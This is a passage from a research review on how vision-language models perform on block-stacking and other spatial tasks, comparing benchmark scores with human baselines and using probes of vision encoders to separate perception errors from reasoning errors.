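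The apparent conflict between these results and those of Zhan and colleagues, whose colour questions were much easier than their questions about totals, may be partly due to the models tested. Their 80.2% came from Gemini 3 Pro, whereas only smaller models answered the separate questions about 12 colours. General-purpose models with three to nine billion parameters scored between 42% and 59% on the questions of Zhan and colleagues. The scenes may explain the rest of the difference. Objects with up to 12 colours and parts that jut out in any direction are harder to follow than a stack on a floor, and the solver also has to avoid counting a cube twice when it appears in both pictures.

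Counting all the cubes in the same kind of object can seem easier for models than it is, because a fixed guess scores fairly well. Each object has 10 to 15 cubes, so only six totals are possible, and always giving the most common one would score 34.0%. The best model scored 40.0%, against 76.7% for people. GPT-5 scored 14.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.0%, both below the score for that fixed guess.

### Choosing a view

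Models score higher on multiple-choice questions, partly because they can guess correctly. Ryu and colleagues use stacks on a three-by-three grid, with one to four blocks on each square, and leave out stacks with severe occlusion. The 600 test questions require models to work out a flat view of a stack, how it would look after a turn or a flip, or the result of joining two stacks.

The wrong options are close to the right one, so an approximate idea of the stack is often not enough to choose correctly. A wrong flat view may lack one block at the top of a column, have one block in the wrong colour, or both. In the turning task, one wrong option shows the correctly turned stack but highlights the wrong block.

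Thirty-one people answered 30 of these questions and averaged 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest among the untrained models, at 46.3%. A model that reliably answered 28% of the questions correctly and chose at random on the rest would score about the same. That 28% is not much better than the counting scores.

Some small models did worse than guessing. Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct scored 17.0% on 600 questions, which is very unlikely to be bad luck. Certain wrong options may have been especially likely to mislead the model, or it may not have given its answers in a usable form.

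Chen and colleagues found a larger difference between scores for counting blocks and for choosing a view. Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.7% on their "3D Views" task, more than three times its score on block counting, while people scored 93.8%. The researchers suggest that a model can partly work out a new view by applying geometric rules. Having answer options to choose from probably helps too.

The October 2026 set has a similar task with three flat views, one of which does not belong to the object. People found the wrong view in 76.7% of cases and Qwen3.5-27B in 55.7%. GPT-5 scored 33.0%, no better than guessing, compared with 43.8% on the questions of Ryu and colleagues. These differences show how much a model's score on choosing a view can depend on the objects and the answer options.

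### Matching pieces to a solid

Patel's puzzles require more than reading one stack. Two pictures show a solid made of cubes, and each of four options shows two separate pieces. The pieces in only one option can form the solid. The solver may turn and move the pieces but not use their mirror images.

The generator creates wrong options by moving one cube in a correct piece or replacing a piece with its mirror image. Neither change affects the number of cubes, so counting them cannot rule out an option. A checking program tries each piece in all 24 rotations and all possible positions to confirm that exactly one option works.

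GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the three models, scored 50.0%. At its maximum reasoning effort, it used an average of about 43,000 tokens per puzzle, which cost 95 cents at list price. Claude Fable 5 scored 39.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 27.5%, and its confidence interval of 22.8% to 32.5% includes the 25% expected from guessing.

These scores do not show how the models would do on typical puzzles. Patel gave GPT-5.5 168 puzzles, then selected 100 that it got wrong and the 20 that it took longest to solve. This selection makes the test hard, and may make it unusually hard for models that resemble GPT-5.5.

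The test also has no formal human score. Patel checked that the pictures allow a solver to reject every wrong option, but describes some puzzles as quite challenging. The test therefore shows that recent models with long reasoning can still fail at exact block geometry, but it doesn't measure how far behind people they are.

Accuracy depended heavily on the shape of the solid. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 81.0% on puzzles about splitting a block and 74.5% on puzzles inspired by woodworking joints, but only 34.4% on puzzles with rectangular loops. Claude Fable 5 also scored higher on the first two groups than on the loops. Patel suggests this may be because the splitting and joint puzzles start from a complete rectangular solid, so a solver can reject some options when a corner is missing or a cube sticks out.

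The layout of the pictures mattered less. One version showed the model everything in a single large image, and the other two showed the solid and the options as separate images. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45.0% with the single image and 53.3% in one of the versions with separate images. With 120 puzzles, this difference could be due to chance.

All three models failed on eight puzzles in every layout. Patel's tentative impression, from looking at examples, was that the shared failures more often involved small cavities, hidden contact surfaces, or several plausible ways to join the pieces, but this effect was not measured.

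### Where models match or beat people

The container question in the October 2026 set is the clearest case of models doing better than people on a block task. Gemma4-31B was right 91.6% of the time, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right 88.0% of the time. Of the 30 volunteers, 22 (73.3%) were right. The best model score is above the confidence interval for people.

This question requires less detail than a count, because a solver mainly needs an object's overall length, width and height to decide whether it fits. A mistake about a cube in the middle may not change the answer. Models can also write the measurements down and compare them. Written reasoning with instructions for breaking down the task raised the twelve smaller models' average score on this question by 13.8 points, but barely changed their scores on the counts by colour.

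Models also beat people at deciding whether an object has a column above a given height. The best model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, scored 90.0%, while the human volunteers scored 63.3%. But 77 of the 100 questions have the same answer, so always giving that answer would score 77%, which also beats the volunteers and is only 13 points below the model.

On other questions, people and models scored too similarly to tell which is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.0% at counting visible floors and people scored 70.0%, but 30 human answers are too few to establish a difference of that size. When judging whether an object's outline is symmetrical, people scored 53.3% and the best model scored 61.0%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 58.0%, so neither result demonstrates much ability.

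Gemini 2.5 Pro also outscored people on one non-block task in the game scenes. Tong and colleagues report that it scored 77.4% on pattern matching in the games held back from training, compared with 73.8% for people.

Some block tasks are hard for people too. Rim and colleagues showed people two views of a structure and asked how many objects were visible in one view but not in the other. Participants answered correctly about 46% of the time, whether the second view was a quarter turn or a half turn away. In the October 2026 set, only 7 of 30 volunteers completely and correctly described how two voxel objects differed, and the best model scored 2.0%. People count small stacks almost without error, so a model's failure to do so is stronger evidence of a specific visual problem than its failure on these harder tasks.

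## Telling a perception error from a reasoning error

A model that gives the wrong number of blocks may have made a perception error, meaning it misread the picture, or a reasoning error, meaning it read the picture correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. The two need different fixes, since better visual features would not help a model that adds badly.

The stack of nine blocks, with column heights of 2 2, 2 1 and 1 1 in rows from back to front, can illustrate both perception and reasoning errors. A model makes a perception error if it reads the right-hand column of the middle row as two blocks high instead of one, then correctly adds 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 and answers 10. If it correctly states that seven blocks are in view but gives 7 as the total, it makes a reasoning error, because it overlooks the two hidden blocks needed to support blocks above them.

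The final number doesn't show whether a model made a perception error or a reasoning error. In a stack with six columns and nine blocks, a model that misreads a one-block column as two blocks high will answer 10 if it adds correctly. A model that reads all six heights correctly can also answer 10 if it adds them wrong. A model that makes both errors can answer 9, which exact-match scoring counts as correct.

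In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2026) checked whether models that solved a visual puzzle had also read the picture correctly. They paired each of 150 puzzles about shapes and patterns with a second question about something the solver has to see, such as the number of triangles in the figure. Models sometimes solved the puzzle but got the second question wrong. The researchers then reviewed the written answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model and the best one on these puzzles, and classified every mistake as perception, reasoning or arithmetic. Of its correct answers, 29.0% contained a misreading of the picture, and only 54.8% had no errors of any kind. Some of the misreadings may not have affected the answer, so 29.0% can't be taken as the share of correct answers that were right by luck.

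### Showing the same blocks in an easier form

One way to separate the errors is to ask the same question about an easier-to-read version of the picture. If the model now answers correctly, it can do the counting and arithmetic the question needs, and its earlier mistake came from misreading the original picture.

One of the 13 tasks in the October 2026 set is to count the blocks of each colour in an object. To tell perception errors from reasoning errors on this task, each of the 100 objects was also redrawn as flat square tiles, one per block. The tiles kept the blocks' colours but were shuffled and spaced so that none touched or overlapped. The instructions stayed the same except for the sentence describing the picture. Without written reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B counted every colour correctly for 3.0% of the objects in the 3D views and 52.4% of them as flat tiles.

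Most of the remaining errors on the tiles came from confusing gold with yellow. In 187 of the model's 238 wrong answers over five runs, the only mistake was reporting one gold block as yellow. Treating the two as one colour raises the score on the tiles to 89.8%, though it barely helped on the 3D views. Qwen3.5-27B can therefore count coloured squares, tell most of the colours apart and format its answers as required, so weakness in those skills cannot explain its 3.0% score.

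The objects had 11.4 blocks on average. The model's counts added up to an average of 11.5 for the tiles and 14.9 for the 3D views. The model may have counted some blocks twice because they appeared in both views, but the testers did not check this directly.

If that is the cause, some of these mistakes are hard to call perception errors. A solver could see every block correctly in both pictures and then fail to work out which blocks appear in both. The tiles remove that step, but they also remove the occlusion and the slanted faces, so the rise of 49 points is the combined effect of removing all three difficulties. The testers could separate these effects by removing one difficulty at a time, for instance by showing a single 3D view of an object with no hidden blocks and then adding the second view. They also tried the tiles on only one model.

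### Replacing the picture with text

A tester can also replace the picture with a written description of the scene, such as a height map, and ask the same question. A wrong answer then can't come from misreading the picture.

How much this reveals depends on the question. With the height map of the nine-block stack written out, counting the blocks means adding six small numbers, so a correct answer shows only that the model can add. Asking for the outline seen from the right is a better test, because the model still has to find the tallest column in each row and put the rows in the correct order. In both cases, the tester has already converted the flat picture into a 3D structure. Written descriptions of the front, side and top views leave more of that conversion to the model.

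The October 2026 set includes one comparison of this kind. After fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on colour counting, the testers asked it which colours were most common in each object. It was right 35.0% of the time from the pictures and 99.0% of the time from a written list of the true counts. Its only error with the list was a misspelled colour name, so the model could clearly find the largest number.

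Text can also be harder for a model to read than a picture. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 2D puzzle games that come without instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of one game in several formats. Given the board as a grid of 64 by 64 numbers, it used between 200 and 300 moves and still failed. Given a picture of the same board, it needed 12 to 24. Banwait ran each format only once, so these numbers are rough. In the text version, a cell and the one directly below it are 64 numbers apart, so the model has to reconstruct which cells touch. A model that fails on a text version may have misread the text, so the failure doesn't prove a reasoning error.

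The text may instead contain too much. On a harder level of the same game, the model used up all its moves when it had only screenshots. It finished in six moves once it also had a written briefing on what each object did and how the game worked. Banwait concludes that the model's planning was sound and that faulty perception caused the failure. But the briefing also gave the model the rules, which a player cannot see in a screenshot and normally has to discover by trying things out.

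### Checking the written reasoning line by line

When a model writes out its steps, a tester can compare each statement with the known structure of the scene. This comparison revealed the wrong column heights in the *SpatialViz-Bench* puzzle.

An audit of the October 2026 set covered 65 pieces of written reasoning, five for each of the set's 13 tasks. For each task, one piece came from the best open model on that task and the other four from GPT-5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The auditors marked 457 notable passages, and in 222 of them the model misread the picture. At least one such misreading appeared in 42 of the 44 pieces that ended in a wrong answer. Passages in which the model read the scene correctly appeared in 16 of the 21 pieces with a right answer, but in only 3 of the 44 with a wrong one.

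The models often misread the scene early and built on the mistake. The open models in particular tended to repeat earlier steps instead of rechecking the picture, and many reached their token limit while doing so.

The audit is strong evidence that misreadings go along with wrong answers, but it does not show that they caused them. The same reasoning can contain a harmless misreading and a separate error of logic, and some reasoning reached the right answer despite being full of misreadings. The auditors also had complete reasoning only for the open models. For GPT-5 and the two Gemini models, they had summaries collected from the companies' chat interfaces, not from the scored runs. In the chat interface, GPT-5 also ran code to crop pictures and check pixel values.

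Correcting a false statement in a model's reasoning and letting it continue is a better test of what caused the error. Zhang (2026) did this in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, asking six open VLMs which of two overlapping shapes in a picture was in front. In each model's reasoning, Zhang replaced the first statement about which shape was in front with a true one. Five of the models then scored 14 to 35 points higher than when they answered without written reasoning. The sixth, Molmo-7B-D, scored 12 points lower than when it answered without written reasoning, so a correct statement about the picture was not enough for it.

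Zhang also sorted 3,014 cases in which seven small open models were right when they answered directly but wrong after reasoning step by step. In 57% of these cases, the last relation the model wrote before its conclusion was false. In another 24%, the relation was true but the answer did not follow from it. A model might write that the hexagon is in front of the circle and then answer that the circle is not behind the hexagon. The rest contained no clear statement of the relation.

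For Qwen3-VL-8B, 96% of these cases ended in a false relation. For Molmo-7B-D, only 23% did, while 61% had a true relation but a wrong answer. Although the two models had a similar number of such cases, Qwen3-VL-8B would probably benefit more from training in reading pictures, and Molmo-7B-D from training in drawing conclusions.

### When written reasoning makes the answer worse

In all 3,014 cases, the model answered correctly before it wrote any reasoning. A false statement in the reasoning therefore does not prove that the model could not read the picture, because the mistake may have arisen while the model was writing.

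To test whether the picture still affected the answer after the model had reasoned, Zhang kept the model's reasoning but removed its conclusion, then swapped the picture for one in which the other shape was in front. On a scale from 0 (the picture makes no difference) to 100 (the answer always follows the picture), the seven models scored between 3.0 and 76.5 when they answered directly, and between 2.0 and 8.9 with their own reasoning in place. The length of the text did not explain the lower scores, since neutral filler of the same length changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points when it came in a separate turn before the answer. Showing the picture again after the reasoning raised accuracy by no more than 0.8 points.

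Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, answered from the picture when it contradicted what they had written. Three other commercial models, which Zhang ran with their reasoning setting off, answered from their own text.

Step-by-step reasoning also lowers scores on a wider range of spatial questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 13 collections of multiple-choice questions, mostly about everyday scenes. Telling the models to reason step by step lowered their accuracy by 3% on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, fell from 62.7% to 59.7%. OpenAI's models changed little, with GPT-4o gaining half a point and GPT-5 losing slightly more.

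In another test, Kancheti and colleagues replaced every picture with a plain grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose this option 76.4% of the time when it answered directly, but only 43.4% when it reasoned first. Another model described a cave entrance at the bottom of the blank picture and gave its coordinates. The question had asked about a cave and some trees, and caves are usually lower than trees. These mistakes count as perception errors by definition, even though the pictures were blank.

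In the October 2026 set, changing the limit on reasoning length had a mixed effect on the average score of Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B on block scenes.

| Task | No reasoning | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the different colours | 49.0% | 56.7% | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Count all the blocks | 37.4% | 20.7% | 20.3% | 19.8% |
| Find the flat view that does not belong | 51.5% | 49.6% | 45.9% | 45.8% |

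Kanade and Ganu suggest that written reasoning helps when words can capture what the picture shows and does harm when they can't. That fits the first row. A model can list the colours one at a time and check each against the list. To count the blocks, it has to work out how two views of the same object fit together, and in one long piece of reasoning a model kept reconsidering this.

The drop in block-counting accuracy may look worse than it is. Always guessing the same number scores 34.0% on this task, so much of the models' 37.4% without reasoning may have come from guessing a typical number. With reasoning, they may have replaced those guesses with less accurate counts. Either way, if the main problem were too little time to reason, longer reasoning limits should have raised the score.

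### What GPT-6 Astra received on ARC-AGI-3

In games, too, a perception error and a reasoning error can produce the same wrong answer. In the Sokoban question about where the player ends up, a model that places the player one square too far left at the start but follows every move correctly will usually answer one square too far left. A model that reads the starting square correctly but skips a move to the right gives the same answer.

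In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional games that the model received as text. Its vision encoder played no part in the result, so the score doesn't measure how well the model reads scenes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that actions in the games "only return a text representation of each frame". The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, says in a footnote that the new model ran in the setup with those two settings.

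The score is still strong evidence of spatial reasoning, because the model had to find the objects in a grid of numbers, discover the rules and plan its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it kept compact notes with the coordinates of objects and controls, and it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. If GPT-6 Astra miscounts the blocks in a drawing, the reason is therefore unlikely to be a general inability to keep track of positions. The score doesn't show how often it would miscount them.

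Other systems have also done well from text. The makers of Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, report that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% with tools for searching and editing files and no screenshots. The strongest models, with a good setup, can evidently handle the kind of number grid that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to read in Banwait's trial. But some entrants do use pictures. The winning program in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) could switch between a picture of the board, a text grid and a tool for zooming in on regions. A score on these games therefore needs a description of what the model received.

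Memory also affects scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. Its 99.9% score came from a setup that preserved its private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. A similar change raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI found that the older model had to work out the game afresh at every move under the old settings. Many of its failures that looked like poor reasoning came from lost information.

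### Whether the two errors can be separated at all

Perception and reasoning arguably can't be cleanly separated. In the nine-block stack, the back left column is two blocks high, but its lower block is completely hidden. A model that calls this column one block high has either misread the picture or failed to apply the rule that blocks do not float. A VLM also has no separate parts for the two jobs, since its language model processes visual tokens and words in one sequence. The model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

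Testers can handle hidden blocks by deciding in advance which statements require no inference, such as the number of visible blocks, which Rim and colleagues asked for separately. Testers can check these statements without knowing which part of the model produced them, so the definition still applies even though the model lacks separate parts for perception and reasoning.

The doubt about written reasoning is more serious, and it weakens any audit that only reads the text. In Zhang's experiments, a probe could still recover the true order of the shapes from the language model's internal numbers while the model was writing the false one. But experiments that change the picture or the text and measure how the answers change do not require the written reasoning to be an accurate record. The flat tiles and the written list of true counts are both such experiments.

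These experiments don't show why a model makes a false statement about a picture. The vision encoder may have lost the height of a column, or the visual features may contain it and the language model may fail to use it. The written answer would be the same in both cases.

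## The explanation that the vision encoder loses the information

If the visual features don't contain the height of a column, the language model can only guess it. Many researchers have suspected that this is why VLMs misread simple scenes. Their argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. An encoder that learns by matching pictures to captions keeps what captions mention.
2. Captions rarely give exact positions or counts.
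3. The visual features therefore lack exact positions and counts.
4. The language model gets nothing from the picture except these features, so it cannot recover what they lack.

The final step is sound. Let S be the stack, V its visual features and A the model's answer. Information theory then gives

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; V)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A larger language model cannot get around this limit. Neither can the side route in Qwen3-VL, because its extra features come from the same encoder.

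The premise about captions is plausible too, but the step to the third line is weaker. Caption matching neither rewards nor penalises an encoder for keeping the number of blocks. To recognise blocks, the encoder has to register edges and colours in particular places, and traces of these may remain in the features. Caption matching also uses one list of numbers for the whole picture, whereas a VLM starts from a separate list for each patch, so a detail missing from the single list may still be present in the patch lists.

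### Early support for the explanation

Much of the support for this explanation comes from two 2024 studies. To find pictures that CLIP confuses, Tong, Liu and colleagues, in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, chose pairs for which CLIP produced nearly identical lists of numbers but DINOv2, a Meta encoder trained only on pictures, produced clearly different ones. When they asked VLMs about the visible differences, even GPT-4V, a leading model at the time, was often wrong.

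In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues tested vision encoders without a language model. They trained small models to predict the depth and slant of visible surfaces from the encoders' frozen features, and checked whether the features of a point stayed similar when the camera moved. CLIP did poorly on depth. Even the better encoders had trouble matching points between widely separated views, which suggests they would also struggle with tasks that show a stack from two sides.

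Both studies predate SigLIP 2, the encoder family used in Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. They also measured similarity and surface shape rather than block counts.

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of seven tasks with flat shapes that are very easy for people. The tasks include judging whether two circles overlap, counting how often two lines cross, and counting nested squares. Four models working without tools averaged 58.1% accuracy, compared with 24% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at 77.8%, and GPT-4o scored 50.2%.

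Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues argued that vision encoders may not capture the exact size and position of a circle because these are hard to put into words. The encoder also processes the picture before the question comes in, so it cannot extract more detail about the gap between two circles when the question asks about it.

Some of the results fit this explanation. Errors were most common when shapes were close together, and moving the overlapping circles apart raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's counting accuracy from 66% to 100%. Other results fit it badly, such as the finding that making the pictures larger had little effect on most tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro also counted five interlocking circles correctly every time but never got six right. When it miscounted a larger group, it answered "five" in 99.7% of cases, probably because the Olympic logo has five rings. If the encoder had lost the detail,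 the wrong answers should have varied more.

### Swapping the encoder

If the encoder is the problem, a better one should help even when everything else stays the same. Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* with LLaVA-1.5, an older open VLM with seven billion parameters. They built versions with CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and Apple's AIMv2 as the encoder, and kept the language model, the training data and the two training stages the same.

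*The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), by the same group, reports that accuracy on CountBenchQA, a set of counting questions about ordinary pictures, rose from 46.8% for LLaVA-1.5 to 73.9% for the version with the AIMv2 encoder. Giving the encoder explicit row and column positions had mixed effects.

The 27-point gain means that the choice of encoder matters, but it doesn't prove that the weaker encoder had lost the counts. Its features may contain them in a form that the language model could not learn to use from LLaVA's fairly small training set. Researchers turned to probes because a complete VLM's score cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

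### How a probe experiment works

A probe predicts a fact, such as a block count, from frozen visual features. The simplest kind averages the lists of all *n* patches and calculates one score for each possible answer *k*:

v̄ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

scoreₖ = wₖ · v̄ + bₖ

The linear probe picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights wₖ and the constants bₖ, so the probe can do little processing of its own.

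Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues used linear probes to test their own suspicion. They probed two small VLMs: LLaVA-OneVision (0.5 billion parameters, with a SigLIP encoder) and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 (4.2 billion parameters, with a CLIP encoder). They used 8,880 pictures for training and 1,110 for testing on the circle task, and 4,410 and 945 on the line task.

The probes were right at least 99.47% of the time on both tasks, and probes on the features after the connector gave almost the same result. The complete models did far worse. On the line task, LLaVA-OneVision scored 37.8% and Phi-3.5 scored 33.1%, about the same as guessing among three answers. On the circle task, they scored 83.6% and 73.2%.

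Even the CLIP features therefore contained the answers. A probe trained only on circles close to touching was also perfect on circles farther apart, but a probe trained on the easier, distant circles failed on the close ones. This matters for later probes because a low score can come from the choice of training pictures.

These two tasks have only two or three possible answers and no depth. A block stack requires many more facts at once.

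### Reading a whole grid

*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that demand with a task that requires the model to read every cell. The model is given a square grid of coloured cells and a key that assigns a number to each colour, and it must write out the grid as numbers. The picture is always 512 by 512 pixels, so the cells get smaller as their number increases.

When the grids had three colours, GPT-5-mini copied 97.3% of the 6×6 grids without a mistake but none of the 9×9 grids. Gemini 3 Flash copied 97.3% of the 9×9 grids without a mistake but none of the 20×20 grids. The open models failed on smaller grids. At 12×12, Qwen3-VL-8B got 35.0% of the individual cells right, barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

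Zhang and colleagues then trained shallow probes on the encoder outputs of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, before the connector. Both probes read every cell correctly on 32 by 32 grids. The encoders had therefore kept the colour and position of all 1,024 cells, although the complete models could not correctly report a grid of 144.

A 32-by-32 grid suits these encoders unusually well, because each cell fills exactly one 16-pixel patch. On denser grids the probes began to fail:

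| Grid | Cell size | Qwen3-VL-8B probe | InternVL3.5-8B probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 16 pixels | 100% | 100% |
| 48 by 48 | 10.7 pixels | 72.3% | 98.8% |
| 64 by 64 | 8 pixels | 54.8% | 69.3% |

The probes were more accurate on cells inside one patch than on cells that a patch boundary cuts through. Their accuracy also dropped at the same places in the picture whatever the grid size, which suggests that the encoders do lose some fine detail.

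The complete models' errors followed a different pattern from the probe's. In both open models, accuracy mostly fell from left to right and from top to bottom, the order in which the models write the numbers. If the encoder's weak spots had caused these errors, the errors should have appeared in the same places as the probe's.

### Probes on block scenes

Zhan and colleagues trained a probe to count stacked blocks from frozen features. It gave the exact total for 55.8% of the pictures, whereas no untrained VLM scored above 19.0% on their counting questions. They take this as proof that the encoder extracts enough geometric information. That conclusion is too strong, because the probe was wrong on 44% of the pictures, but the result does rule out an encoder that discards nearly all information about the count.

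The October 2026 set has the most detailed probe experiments on blocks. For each of 14 encoders, the testers first averaged the patch features of each of the two views and trained simple probes on these averages, using about 80 objects at a time. They compared the results with those of probes trained on shuffled answers.

These probes could estimate quantities. The testers measured how well with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe orders all objects correctly by number of blocks and about 0 if its order is random. SigLIP 2 reached 0.70, DINOv2 0.53 and CLIP 0.44, while shuffled answers rarely gave more than 0.09. Depth Anything V2, a version of DINOv2 trained further on depth, reached 0.65.

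This ranking doesn't fit the first premise well. The best and worst of the four encoders both learned from captions, and the one that learned from pictures alone came third. But SigLIP 2 was also trained for goals other than caption matching, so the premise may still hold for CLIP.

The same probes almost never got the block count right for every colour. The best encoder reached 3.5%, and depth training didn't help. The VLMs also did poorly, scoring between 0% and 7.2%, so this looked like good evidence that the encoders lose the exact counts.

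The testers then trained new probes on 800 objects and stopped averaging the patches in advance. One of these, an attention probe, shortens each patch's list to 256 numbers and learns eight sets of weights. Each set produces a weighted average

r = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

in which the weights add up to 1 and depend on what each patch contains. One set could concentrate on red patches, for instance, and ignore the background. A small network converts the eight averages into 12 colour counts. Another design, the sum probe, calculates a small contribution to each colour from every patch and adds them all up.

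| Features | Probe | Training objects | All colours right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, encoder | Averaged patches | About 80 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, encoder | Averaged patches | 900 | 21.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, encoder | Attention | 800 | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, encoder | Sum | 800 | 77.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after connector | Attention | 800 | 65.0% |
| Gemma4-31B, encoder | Averaged patches | About 80 | 3.5% |
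| Gemma4-31B, encoder | Averaged patches | 900 | 15.0% |
| Gemma4-31B, encoder | Attention | 800 | 44.7% |
| Gemma4-31B, encoder | Sum | 800 | 37.3% |

Without written reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B itself scored 3.0% and Gemma4-31B scored 4.0%. The first probes scored low because they were trained on too little data and because averaging removed the differences between patches.

The connector does not explain Qwen's failure either. It reduces 676 lists per view to 169, but the attention probe did about as well after this step as before it. With 100 test objects, the difference between 61.7% and 65.0% could easily be chance.

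### What a successful probe proves

One objection is that the comparison with the VLM is unfair, because the probe trained on 800 labeled objects from the same generator, while the VLM was given the task for the first time. Training makes a large difference. The attention probe on Qwen's encoder output scored only 14.7% when it trained on 200 objects.

This is a good reason not to say that the VLM "knows" the counts, but it doesn't support the claim that the encoder loses them, because training can't teach a probe to read information that isn't in its input. When the testers fine-tuned Qwen's language model and left the encoder frozen, the VLM itself reached 68.6%.

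However, the probe could have learned patterns in the generator's objects and used them to fill in missing information. For example, every object has 10 to 15 blocks, and every block above the ground rests on another block. Always predicting the average counts gets no object completely right, so these patterns alone cannot produce a score of 65%. Combined with partial information, they might account for some of it. Testing the same probe on objects from a different generator would show how much.

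A second objection is that the probe may be calculating the counts itself from features that only imply them. A large enough network could also learn to extract the block count from the original pixels, but that would not show that the pixels represent the count explicitly. The attention probe is small compared with a VLM, but its first step alone has about 295,000 weights, and its training data contains only 9,600 counts.

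How much the probe's complexity matters depends on the claim being tested. A successful probe of any complexity refutes the claim that the encoder destroys the information. But a complicated probe is weak evidence against the claim that the encoder fails to present the information in a convenient form. The averaged probe is simpler, and its 21.0% suggests that the counts are not easy to read off. Running the attention probe on raw pixels, or on the output of an encoder with random weights, would measure how much the trained encoder contributes.

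In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object in a picture was relative to another, and trained probes on the language model's activations just before it answered. For questions about above and below, the probe was right 94.1% of the time, but the model chose correctly between the two only 58.5% of the time. Strengthening the signal inside the model raised its accuracy to 79%, which made it seem as if the model had the information but hadn't been using it.

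They then replaced every picture with a plain grey one. The model's accuracy on these questions was 59.6%, about the same as before, and strengthening the signal helped nearly as much as it had with the real pictures. For left and right, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 49.4% without the picture. The model was using the picture for left and right but not for above and below, where it mostly answered "above".

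Liao and colleagues conclude that the 94.1% reflects this habit. That can't be the whole explanation, because a fixed habit doesn't distinguish one question from another, and always predicting the more common answer would be right only 69% of the time. The probe must have used something that varied, either the picture or the names of the objects in the question, which can suggest the answer because a lamp, for instance, is usually above a floor. Training the probe on internal numbers from the grey pictures could show which it used.

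Encoder probes avoid part of this problem. The encoder finishes before the question enters the language model, so a probe on its output cannot pick up clues from the question's wording. The experiment is still a reason not to assume that the model uses information just because a probe can read it.

Liao and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that the encoder loses the information. On questions about front and back, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 31.4% with the picture and 45.1% with the grey one. A model with no depth information would score about 50% by guessing. To score well below that with the picture, the model has to get some information from it and then draw the opposite conclusion. The same model did well on differently worded depth questions in two other tests.

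Nearly all of the 14 models tested showed the same general pattern. Two of them, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-8B, share a language model but have different encoders, and they succeeded and failed on the same kinds of question. Two models are a small sample, but the result suggests that these errors depend more on the language model than on the encoder.

### How much of the explanation survives

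The encoder may lose some information, but the gap between 65.0% for the probe and 93.3% for people doesn't measure how much. The probe's accuracy was still rising when the training objects ran out, and the sum probe had already reached 77.0% on the encoder output. A probe's accuracy is only a lower bound on the information in the features, as the jump from 1.5% to 61.7% on the same encoder shows.

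The scores limit how many of Qwen3.5-27B's errors the encoder can explain. Out of 100 objects, the model got about 97 wrong, and the probe after the connector got about 35 wrong. Even if missing information caused all of the probe's errors, it would account for at most about 35 of the model's 97. The true maximum is somewhat higher if the probe got some answers right by using regularities in the generator's output. The best probe for Gemma4-31B reached 44.7%, so the encoder could be responsible for more than half of that model's failures.

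The explanation is more convincing for very fine detail. A fully visible cube with 64-pixel edges covers about 42 patches, far more than the cells that Zhang and colleagues' probes failed to read. At a quarter of that width and height, the cube covers fewer than three patches, and the visible strip of a partly hidden block may be narrower than one patch. The encoder may lose some of that detail.

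The evidence also fits a weaker version of the explanation, in which the encoder keeps the counts but stores them in a form that is hard to use. This would explain why LLaVA improved so much with another encoder and why the probes needed hundreds of examples. But how hard the counts are to use depends on the language model as well as the encoder, so the encoder would be only part of the cause.

It is still unclear whether vision encoders preserve several properties of block scenes. In the October 2026 set, probes on averaged features did little or no better than with shuffled answers at deciding whether an object's outline is symmetrical or whether blocks of one colour are connected. The testers didn't repeat these probes with 800 objects or without averaging. A probe for the complete height map, including the hidden blocks, would most directly test whether an encoder's features contain enough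 information to reconstruct a stack.

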